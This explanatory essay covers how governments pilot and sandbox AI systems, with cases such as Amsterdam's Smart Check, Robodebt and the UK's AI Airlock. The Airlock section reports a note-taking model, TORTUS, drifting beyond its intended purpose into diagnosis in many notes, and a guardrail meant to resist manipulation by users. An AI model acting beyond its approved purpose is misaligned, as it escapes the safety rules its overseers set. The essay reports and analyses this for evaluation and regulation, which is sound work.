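The UK government had run well over 100 pilots in five years when the Cabinet Office published a review of them, *Trying It Out* (Jowell, 2003). Jowell wanted to reserve the word "pilot" for a rigorous early evaluation that takes place while the evidence can still change the policy. An impact pilot measures what a policy achieves, compared with what would have happened without it. A process pilot is used to find the best way to deliver the policy. In the benefits office, an impact pilot could show whether claimants get correct decisions sooner with the assistant, and a process pilot could show whether caseworkers should see its draft before or after they read the file.

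Jowell thought that a pilot which exposes a bad policy should count as a success, because it prevents a larger failure. But many British pilots had no chance of succeeding in this way, because by the time a policy became law, it contained compromises that nobody wanted to reopen. If the policy came from an election manifesto, ministers had also staked their reputations on it and had little reason to commission research that might discredit it. American states could more easily try a policy and drop it, because nobody had yet promised it to the whole country. The psychologist Donald Campbell had already written in 1969 that a political system that has committed itself to its reforms in advance "cannot tolerate learning of failure" (quoted in Ettelt and Mays, 2013, *DH policy pilots*).

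Pressure also comes from people who want the policy. When the government piloted an allowance for teenagers who stayed on at school, members of parliament from neighbouring areas demanded it for their own constituents.

Jowell calls a pilot redundant if the policy is already "cast in stone", but recommends one even when a manifesto has promised the policy, because the pilot may reveal harm to particular groups. These positions are compatible if officials say openly what they are still willing to change. A council that has already bought the assistant can pilot ways of using it, as long as it doesn't present this as a test of whether to buy it. PIRU, a British policy research unit, lists other purposes for pilots, such as starting a policy early in some places or showing others how to carry it out. These are reasonable aims, but a pilot can achieve them without anyone testing whether the policy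 works.

Jowell also doubted that governments could define success before a pilot began. He thought officials would add so many caveats to the targets that they became "void for vagueness", so he suggested publishing a timetable for releasing the results instead. A timetable makes it harder to suppress bad results, but a project's supporters can still decide afterwards what counts as success.

### A pilot that Amsterdam stopped

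Amsterdam's welfare office began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. Until then, caseworkers screened each application for benefits and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted software that would flag fewer people and be right more often.

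The data scientists trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 pieces of information, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The data scientists left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Leaving out nationality doesn't make a model treat nationalities equally, because other facts may be correlated with it. The city therefore tested the results, which meant choosing a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives figures for the first model that show why the choice matters. The chance that an applicant is wrongly flagged is the share of the group that the model flags, multiplied by the share of those flags that are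 wrong:

Non-Dutch applicants: 53.0% × 33.3% ≈ 17.7%

Dutch applicants: 34.6% × 39.6% ≈ 13.7%

Flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To wrongly flag only 13.7% of non-Dutch applicants while still flagging 53% of them, the model would have to be wrong about only 26% of those it flagged. The gap between the two groups in how often flags were wrong would then grow from 6 percentage points to 14. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow when the city corrected the model.

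The city first ran the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators checked the applications it flagged, but the results had no consequences for applicants, much as in shadow mode. After finding a strong bias against migrants, the data scientists changed how much weight each past case had in training. This nearly removed the bias by nationality, and the city began a live pilot in 2023. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

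| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers without the model | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model, no consequences | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30%; people with a non-Western nationality, almost twice as likely as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, no consequences | Almost equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

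Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A gap of 22% would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance alone would be about one in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, that probability would fall to about one in thirty. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, which makes sense statistically. But the city could no longer say that the software did not discriminate, and every further test would have involved real applicants. In November 2023 the city's social affairs official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with such a biased algorithm.

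The city may also have lost its best comparison, an independent human review of the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person was to review the applications the model screened, while Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the earlier screening. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, a translated entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them, which fits the second account better. A caseworker who already knows the label can't provide an independent comparison, so the benefits office should have some caseworkers screen claims without seeing the assistant's flags. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the software as out of use but still claims that the model judges applications better than staff do, which could easily mislead other cities that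 consult it.

Smart Check was a success by Jowell's standard, because the city asked whether the model was fair and better than caseworkers, and accepted that it was neither. It probably helped that politicians had more to lose by continuing than by stopping, because the project had cost only about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy, and a national scandal over false accusations of fraud had made officials afraid of causing another.

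The pilot looks less successful to the people it was meant to serve. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it asked the city to end the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, later wondered whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build software to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The pilot tested only Smart Check, so it offered no comparison with either alternative.

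Stopping the pilot also meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city had measured as biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", and he has a point. But the caseworkers' bias is a reason to correct their decisions, not to keep software that flagged more people without finding more errors.

### Robodebt's pilot came after the decision

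Australia's Robodebt scheme also began with a pilot. The scheme was meant to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The department compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records divided by 26. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that if the averaged income was higher and the person couldn't show that it was wrong, the department demanded money back.

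Averaging annual income over fortnights works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars, which averages 1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was likely to fail for the people it targeted.

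A Cabinet committee approved the scheme as a budget measure on 25 March 2015. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, dates the start of the pilot to April, so the government had adopted the policy before it had any pilot results.

The pilot could have tested the method by comparing averaged incomes with payslips, but officials seem to have learned mostly how people respond to letters. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* reports that 1,000 people took part and that 58% of those who received a letter didn't respond. In May 2015 Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, emailed that the department took people who made no contact to be "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later admitted to the commission that they might never have received it. Because the department treated silence as agreement, it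 couldn't tell from the pilot whether a debt was correct or the letter had gone to an old address. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, put to Ryman the "cynical view" that silence suited the department, because it could then raise the debt. He denied that officials wanted this outcome.

Officials had received warnings before the pilot began. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commission found no evidence that the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme, received this advice at the time, but a January 2015 brief to its minister did mention that the law might have to change. Macdonald (2023), in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant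 director, objected in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outside groups. Ryman shared her concerns but felt he had too little time.

The proposal that went to the Cabinet committee mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. That year the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with the law, and the scheme resumed after a pause. It continued until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

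By then the department had taken more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people who did not owe it, according to The New Daily (2023). Before the scheme, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the final report quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). At the scheme's height, the department sent about that many letters a week. In a case study of the scheme, Roger Clarke observes that recipients had to prove their innocence with documents from years earlier. Automation therefore multiplied the accusations and moved the work of checking them from the department to people who often couldn't do it.

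A better pilot would have exposed the bad arithmetic. Officials could have taken 300 old files, asked employers for the payslips and calculated each debt by hand. But no pilot could have made the scheme lawful, because legality doesn't depend on how often a method gives the right answer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any new proposal include a statement of whether it needs a change in the law, with the legal advice attached. It also called for real consultation with frontline staff and publication of the rules behind automated decisions. These measures would have helped only if officials had passed on what they knew, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the legal advice too.

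### Minutes saved and work finished

An honest pilot can still measure the wrong thing. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for writing, summarising and searching. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot of 1,000 licences in the same months. Its staff were mostly satisfied and reported saving time, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that the department had become more productive. In the tasks they observed, people with Copilot made slides faster but less well, and analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less well.

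The two results are compatible. People can save time on an email and then spend it correcting a spreadsheet or taking a longer break. The break may be good for them, but it won't shorten a queue. People are also poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help.

The benefits office could check its staff's estimates of time saved against the number of decisions they make. If 200 caseworkers each save 26 minutes a day, they gain about 87 hours in total, which is the daily work of nearly 12 people on seven-and-a-half-hour days. If each person makes ten decisions a day, that should produce almost 120 extra decisions daily. If the number of correct decisions hasn't risen after three months, the city should ask how the saved time was used before it buys more licences.

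Programmers' work shows a similar gap. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Because the 180% is a maximum, the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Taken at face value, the figures imply that each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

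One likely reason is that a product also depends on steps that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. Suppose a benefit claim takes 30 working days, with one day spent drafting the decision and 29 spent waiting for documents. Even instant drafting would shorten the wait by only about 3%. A pilot that measured drafts per hour would show a large gain, although claimants would barely notice a difference.

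### Why a good result may not travel

Kenya provides an unusually clear test of whether a successful programme still works when a different organisation takes it over. In earlier trials run by charities, hiring extra teachers on short contracts had raised pupils' test scores. When the government tried to do the same nationally, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, randomly assigned schools to teachers hired by an international charity or by the government, on identical contracts. Scores rose significantly with the charity's teachers but not at all with the government's.

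Differences between the teachers explained little of this gap. Bold and colleagues point to bureaucratic and political opposition, which delayed the government's programme and led people to interpret the same contract differently. A short contract may motivate a teacher who expects the employer to enforce it, but not one who expects a union to win permanent jobs for everyone.

An AI pilot often has advantages similar to the charity's. The vendor's best engineers work on site, the caseworkers are volunteers, and a senior manager takes an interest. When the city expands the project, a new manager may get only one afternoon of training and a phone number to call about problems. The city should therefore run part of its pilot with ordinary staff and ordinary support, including at an office that didn't want the assistant.

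A pilot can also help its participants at the expense of people outside it. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested a scheme that helped young, educated job seekers in France to find work. If one candidate gets a job because of better coaching, another may miss out on it. To detect this, the researchers first randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers would receive help in each of 235 local labour markets, from none to all. They then randomly chose who would receive it.

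After eight months, people who received help were more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. But the advantage was temporary, and some of it seems to have come at the expense of eligible people who received no help, especially where jobs were scarce. An ordinary trial would have compared the two groups within each town and counted the unhelped group's loss as part of the programme's benefit.

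The same error could occur in a benefits office. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a hardship fund that can pay 4,000 grants, and the assistant helps half of them write better applications. Of the people it helps, 48% receive a grant, compared with 32% of the others. The pilot shows a gain of 16 percentage points, although the city has paid 4,000 grants, as it would have without the assistant. If everyone used it, the success rate would return to 40%. The city can look for displacement by helping a different share of applicants in each district, provided each district has its own fund. If all districts draw on one fund, people in a district without the assistant lose too, and comparing districts understates the harm.

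Small pilots can also underestimate how well a policy would work at full scale. Jowell describes a late-1990s trial of a wage supplement for low-paid British workers without children. Few eligible people claimed it, partly because publicity was limited and stopped after six months, and because claimants were too scattered to tell each other about it. A national scheme might have become much better known. But a new minimum wage then raised some workers' pay above the limit for claiming, so some of the pilot's findings no longer applied.

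### Three trials of AI tutors

Context can change even the direction of a result, as three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 suggest.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the company's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress there, and enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the teaching site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and their gains were small and similar to those from the site alone. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. Access to a tutor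 lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

The trials differ too much to average their results and conclude that AI tutors do slight harm. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, while the Tennessee students could ignore the tutor and mostly did. The university students may have let the tutor do work that they needed to practise themselves, though a fall in grades alone doesn't show this. The trials also measured different things, and a maths test after eight weeks is weak evidence of how students will do in a final exam. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, so an independent replication would be useful.

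The three trials differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them which difference mattered most. A school in Birmingham that is considering a tutor should first ask who will make sure pupils use it, and for what, and then look for evidence from schools that would answer the same way. The benefits office can do the same with another city's results. If that city's caseworkers had time to read every draft and the office's own caseworkers don't, the city's error rate is a poor forecast of the office's.

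### People who are never hired

Some effects don't show up in any pilot. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) describes a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

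The estimate of 1.5 million is uncertain because it depends on how far the old trend would have continued. Many technology firms also hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply just before white-collar employment began to fall. These could account for much of the gap. But firms that expect AI to do junior work have an obvious reason to hire fewer juniors, and it would be surprising if that had no effect.

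A company's pilot can't settle the argument because it compares employees who have the software with employees who don't, and a graduate who never got an interview belongs to neither group. The effect may also appear at a competitor that cuts its recruitment after hearing about the pilot.

The benefits office could shrink in the same way. Suppose 10% of its 200 caseworkers leave each year and the city stops replacing them because the assistant is doing well. After three years the office has 146 caseworkers, without dismissing anyone. The city would have seen no job losses in a six-month pilot, but by then it would no longer have the staff to go back to the old procedure. The city should count vacancies and new recruits as well as dismissals, and decide before each expansion how many trained staff it must keep.

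### Growing one step at a time

The city can treat each expansion as a new experiment, because each one exposes the city to failures that were impossible at the previous size. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work in the city's 40 offices.

| Step | What the city can learn for the first time | New stop rule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 closed files, no claimants | Whether the rules are lawful and the sums are right | An outside lawyer finds no legal basis for a rule, or a hand check finds a wrong payment |
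| One office | Whether claimants get better decisions sooner | Second caseworkers find serious errors in more than 2% of approved decisions |
| Four ordinary offices, chosen at random, with no vendor staff | Whether the result survives a change of managers | The error rate is twice that of the first office |
| Twenty offices | Whether anyone outside the scheme loses | Waits grow by a week in the other twenty, or advice charities start turning people away |
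| Thirty-nine offices | Whether the city can still do without the assistant | Fewer than 180 caseworkers can decide claims unaided, or an office fails its yearly week without the software |

The earlier stop rules stay in force as the project grows, but each new step also needs its own. For example, an error rate from the first office can't show that charities elsewhere are overwhelmed. Before each step begins, someone who doesn't run the project should write its rule with claimants' representatives, and the council should publish it. Publishing the rule also tells neighbouring areas by when they can expect a decision, which may reduce the pressure to expand early.

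The city should stop the pilot within days if the assistant is hurting people, but give caseworkers several months to get used to the assistant before concluding that it doesn't help. Jowell heard of pilots that led to wrong predictions of failure because they ended before the policy had time to work.

The council's permission should cover only one step and expire on a fixed date. To continue, the project's supporters would have to present results and win another vote. If nobody acts, the expansion ends, whereas the Robodebt scheme went ahead when people stayed silent. The council should also leave any savings out of its budget until the twenty-office step is complete, so that nobody depends on a good result.

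This rollout is slow. If each of the four steps with real claimants takes three months plus three more for appeals, the assistant reaches most of the city only after 18 months, and claimants who would have benefited from it wait longer. The city could shorten a step if the benefits are large and the harms are quick to see, but skipping the four ordinary offices would leave it relying on the vendor's best team, and skipping the twenty offices would hide any displacement.

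The city doesn't always have to start again after a failed step. If the assistant works in four offices but overwhelms the charities at twenty, the city can return to four and pay for more advisers before it tries again. But if a lawyer finds that one of the assistant's rules was never legal, the city has to withdraw it everywhere, find everyone it has affected since the first office, and pay them back.

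## Testing under a regulator's supervision

If a city involves a regulator while the vendor is still testing the city's AI assistant, it is less likely to discover too late that part of the assistant is unlawful. In a regulatory sandbox, firms test a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes under relaxed rules.

The legal scholar Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea of a regulatory sandbox to Mark Walport, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox in 2016, for firms with new financial technology, and by 2024 Ahern knew of similar schemes in 19 of the EU's 27 countries. The comparison with clinical trials is slightly generous, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients, whereas the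 Authority mainly wanted to promote competition and guide firms through rules that weren't written for their products.

### From application to exit report

Suppose the assistant's vendor wants to add a function that sorts claims by how soon a caseworker should look at them. Nobody is sure whether the law would treat this as a to-do list or as a fraud flag. The vendor applies to a sandbox and explains the product and the legal question.

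Supervision takes a lot of staff time, so the regulator has to choose between applicants. In Spain's first call for AI projects, innovation or technical complexity counted for 20% of the score. Ahern points out that regulators have little practice in judging innovation and can be accused of "picking winners" when they choose between firms.

A vendor that gets a place agrees on a test plan with the regulator, covering the question, the method, the length of the trial and the safeguards. The trial can be a simulation, a run on old data or a small release to real users. For the sorting function, the vendor might have to start with closed files, and the city might have to decide every claim within the normal time, whatever its rank. During the trial, the regulator watches the results, answers legal questions and may ask for changes.

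When the test ends, the regulator writes an exit report on what the vendor did and what both sides learned. The regulator might conclude, for example, that the function counts as a fraud flag if it uses records of past investigations. The vendor could then remove those records or accept the stricter rules. It can also show the report to whoever has to approve the product.

### Relaxed rules, legal advice and tests on people

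Regulators use the word "sandbox" for schemes that offer quite different things, and some schemes combine them.

| What the firm gets | Where | What it would mean for the benefits assistant | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed rules | Utah's acne pilot; the proposed US SANDBOX Act | The vendor may do something the law normally forbids | Claimants lose a protection |
| Advice on existing rules | The UK's AI Airlock; the EU's AI sandboxes | The vendor learns which rules apply and how to meet them | Buyers mistake advice for approval |
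| Tests on real people | Articles 60 and 61 of the EU's AI Act | The vendor may try an unfinished product on claimants who agree | Claimants bear the errors |

A vendor that advertises its product as "sandbox-tested" could mean any of these. Ahern cites a worry that firms use sandboxes for "risk-washing", making a product look safer than it has been shown to be. Before buying such a product, the city should ask for the exit report and find out whether the software was ever used on a real case.

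### The EU's rules for sandboxes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on the providers (usually the developers) of "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so older guides are wrong about some of the testing rules.

Under the amended Article 57, every member state must set up at least one AI sandbox or take part in another country's. The provider and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan. According to the definitions printed with *Chapter VI* of the Act, the plan describes the objectives, conditions, timeframe, methodology and requirements. Since the amendment, it must also contain a plan for any real-world test, specifying the places, people and period involved. Specifying these comes close to setting an exposure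 cap, but neither plan's definition includes a stop rule.

The authority can suspend the tests, or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently if nobody can effectively reduce a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority that has spent months helping a firm may be reluctant to use this power, so the city should ask for a sandbox plan listing the observations that would end the test.

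Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others. However, if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, they can't be fined under the AI Act. Nor can they be fined under other laws whose regulators helped to supervise the test and gave guidance. If the assistant cost a household two months' income, the household could seek compensation even if the vendor couldn't be fined.

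Ahern concludes from this exemption from fines that the Act's duties still apply inside a sandbox, since firms would otherwise not need it. Other laws also apply. Article 59 makes a narrow exception that lets certain public-interest projects process personal data, but its conditions may be too burdensome to attract many firms.

The exit report counts in the firm's favour when it seeks approval, but doesn't create a legal presumption that the product complies. Ahern argues that such a presumption would spare firms from proving the same thing twice, but could also make people overestimate a product's safety. The current compromise seems right as long as sandboxes differ so much in what they test.

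Under Article 57, the exit report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, so a firm whose product failed can keep the details private. The authority must publish at least an abstract of its annual report, which covers incidents and lessons, but the abstract might contain only a sentence about a mistake that another city is trying to avoid.

### Real-world tests under Articles 60 and 61

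A provider can also test a high-risk system on people without joining a sandbox. DATUREX's *Art. 60 AI Act* reproduces the conditions as the EU adopted them in 2024. The provider must send a test plan to the national market surveillance authority, which checks that products obey the law. Unless national law rules out tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, even if nobody there has read it.

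The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. In the benefits office, appeals in a comparison involving 10% of decisions would still be outstanding after the first six months. Even a full year might be too short to show whether caseworkers were losing their skills.

People must give informed consent before they take part. *Article 61* requires the provider to give them clear, concise information first. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must also explain how to ask for an output to be reversed or disregarded. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can have their data deleted. Police tests may go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but in that case neither the test nor its outcome may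 harm the people involved.

The 2024 text also requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. It doesn't mention poverty, so the city would have to add its own protection for claimants who can't afford to refuse.

The most important condition for a safe-to-fail test is that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. But the condition doesn't cover the consequences of those outputs, so a test could satisfy it and still do permanent harm, for example if the city reversed a refusal only after an eviction. It also does little for claimants who give up after bad advice, since they won't know to ask for a reversal.

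The provider must report any serious incident. It must also immediately reduce the danger, or else suspend or end the test. It needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly. These duties resemble a stop rule and a recovery plan, but they take effect only after a serious incident.

The original rules applied to a list of sensitive uses, such as benefits, recruitment and policing. The amended Article 60 also covers AI in certain products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a allows member states to permit tests on another group of products, including cars and aircraft, if they first adopt a framework for them.

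### Late and uneven delivery

The amended Act moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites Ahern's 2025 count, in which only Spain had a working AI sandbox, five countries were building one, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans.

Spain has completed a first scheme with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 its AI authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on that experience. The guidelines help answer the common complaint that sandboxes use a lot of public money to help a few chosen firms. Other firms can read them, though they can't ask AESIA about their own products.

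Elsewhere, regulators' capacity is a serious problem. To supervise the benefits assistant, an authority would need people who understand its software, the product rules and the fundamental rights at stake. Ahern warns that countries will differ in how well they supervise and may interpret the same law differently. Firms could then practise arbitrage by choosing the most lenient sandbox.

Suppose one country makes the vendor check 2,000 closed files by hand, while another accepts a demonstration and a slide show. Both countries issue an exit report, and approval bodies have to take either report into account, so the vendor has reason to prefer the second country. Sandboxes are also voluntary, so if the first country insists on the file check, the vendor could skip the sandbox and seek approval in the ordinary way.

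On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed common principles for sandboxes of all kinds. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the principles call for clear conditions of entry, a plan for what happens after the test, and procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm. They also encourage joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. Unlike the AI Act's scheme, the principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

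In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko (2026) considers the proposal behind these principles more interesting than its modest form suggests, because it could simplify regulation from the bottom up and build a shared culture of innovation. It may do both, but the principles are only a recommendation, so they can't stop a country from running a lenient sandbox to attract firms.

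### Seven products in the UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the best-documented AI sandbox so far. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the agency chose seven products from 51 applications and tested them in up to three settings. In simulation workshops, experts discussed invented scenarios. Virtual tests ran the product on controlled data, and real-world tests took place where people would use it.

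| Product | What it does | How the Airlock tested it | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Listens to consultations and drafts notes | All three settings | When does note-taking become diagnosis? |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital | All three settings | Which updates need a new approval? |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Examines tissue slides for cancer | All three settings | Which measures of accuracy make sense? |
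| Nu and Aegis | Chat with people losing weight and monitor them | Workshop only | When does wellness advice become medicine? |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye diseases | Workshop only | How can anyone monitor it with so few patients? |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions that might be cancer | Workshop only | Does it work equally well on all skin tones? |
| Octopath | Examines tissue slides for cancer | Workshop only | Who can check software that finds more than a pathologist? |

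Even the real-world tests used old or synthetic data and stayed separate from patients' care, so they were closer to shadow mode than to a clinical trial. This protected patients completely, but it also prevented anyone from observing how a drafted note affected a patient's treatment.

The most striking result came from TORTUS, which is meant to record what doctors and patients say, not to diagnose. About 39% of its real-world notes showed signs of going beyond that purpose without active safeguards, compared with 20% with them. These notes weren't necessarily wrong, and a suggested diagnosis might be useful. But a product's intended purpose determines which safety rules apply to it, so nobody has checked whether a note-taking product is safe to use for diagnosis.

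TORTUS had two safeguards. The Shell removed statements that the model had made up, and worked in both the virtual and the real-world test. The Context Guardrail was meant to resist users who tried to manipulate the model. It made a clear difference in the virtual test but had no significant effect in the real world, because real users weren't trying to do this. The Shell may therefore account for most of the fall from 39% to 20%. A benefits office could likewise hire hackers to test its assistant and miss the errors caused by ordinary claimants' long, confused questions.

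TORTUS also scored 0.989 for precision in real-world use, which corresponds to roughly one error in 90 items. If a note had 20 items and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.989²⁰ ≈ 20%.

A doctor would then find nothing wrong in four notes out of five, and might soon stop checking. Experts at the workshops expected this decline in checking and suggested tracking how long people spend reviewing a draft and how much of it they change. Clinicians also pointed out that their own notes may not be 99% accurate, so the software shouldn't have to be perfect to be worth using.

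In the weight-loss products, reminders, a memory of past conversations and explanations of blood tests may each carry little risk, but workshop participants thought that together they made a wellness app look like a medical device. Participants paid attention to disclaimers and wording when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but judged mainly by what the product did once they saw concrete examples. If the benefits assistant's vendor adds one small function a month, the city should likewise review what all the functions do together, not only the newest one.

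Several of the other products were used to test ways to control updates. The plan for Safe Summarisation listed the kinds of change its team expected to make, such as new instructions or a new underlying model, and the checks each had to pass. A change that missed a threshold, for example by producing too many invented statements, could not go ahead. DeepX AI showed that a product's risks might change even if its software doesn't. If a clinic stops asking doctors to confirm the results, the same program then provides a different kind of safeguard or no safeguard.

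The agency hired a research firm, Woodnewton, to evaluate the programme independently, using interviews, surveys and observation. Participants were very satisfied with how the agency ran it, and valued having a place where firms and regulators could talk openly. Some found the workshops too theoretical, or dominated by people who knew the regulations best. The six-month schedule was tight, and the programme's technical experts wanted six to twelve months for testing alone. The most consistent request was for the agency to turn what it had learned into clear guidance for everyone.

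This is good evidence that the Airlock was useful to its participants. It wasn't designed to show whether patients will be safer, and it would be unfair to expect that only months after the tests. A fairer measure will be whether the Airlock's lessons change the rules. By the time of the report, the government had published draft regulations allowing firms to agree some updates in advance. The agency had recommended this, but other regulators were moving in the same direction, so it is hard to say how much the Airlock contributed.

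A third phase began in April 2026, with funding of £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026). On 23 November the agency and NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, opened a separate Airlock for mental health. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) cites research finding that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Some of these chatbots may count as medical devices and others may not, so the new scheme starts with the same problem that TORTUS and the weight-loss products raised. It will involve people who have experienced mental illness, who may be better than regulators at noticing when a sympathetic chatbot has begun to act as a therapist.

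### What the financial sandbox measured

The UK's financial sandbox has had longer to produce results. Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues published the best-known study of it in 2024. Firms entered the sandbox in successive groups, so the researchers could compare those already inside with those that were not. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

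The staggered entry makes this better evidence than a simple comparison of accepted and rejected firms, though the regulator still chose whom to admit and when. The researchers think the sandbox helped by reducing regulatory costs and giving investors better information about the firms. Both are plausible, but neither implies that customers were better off. An app that charges poor borrowers high fees could attract investors and survive for years.

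To measure harm, researchers could compare complaints, compensation and customers' losses at firms that had been through the sandbox with those at similar firms that entered later. They would need figures per customer, because a firm that grows faster will receive more complaints even if its service is no worse. No study of this kind seems to have been published, and Ahern says there is little empirical research in general on whether sandboxes work. She also reports mixed findings on whether they increase competition, one of their original aims.

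The financial sandbox may not have hurt anyone, but there is no harm data to confirm this. Small tests limit the number of customers at risk, and a supervising regulator may catch a problem early. These are reasons to expect safety, but after ten years it should be possible to check whether customers were harmed.

### The proposed SANDBOX Act

In September 2025 the Republican US senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hinder an AI product. A company would have to describe the risks and how it would reduce them. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten.

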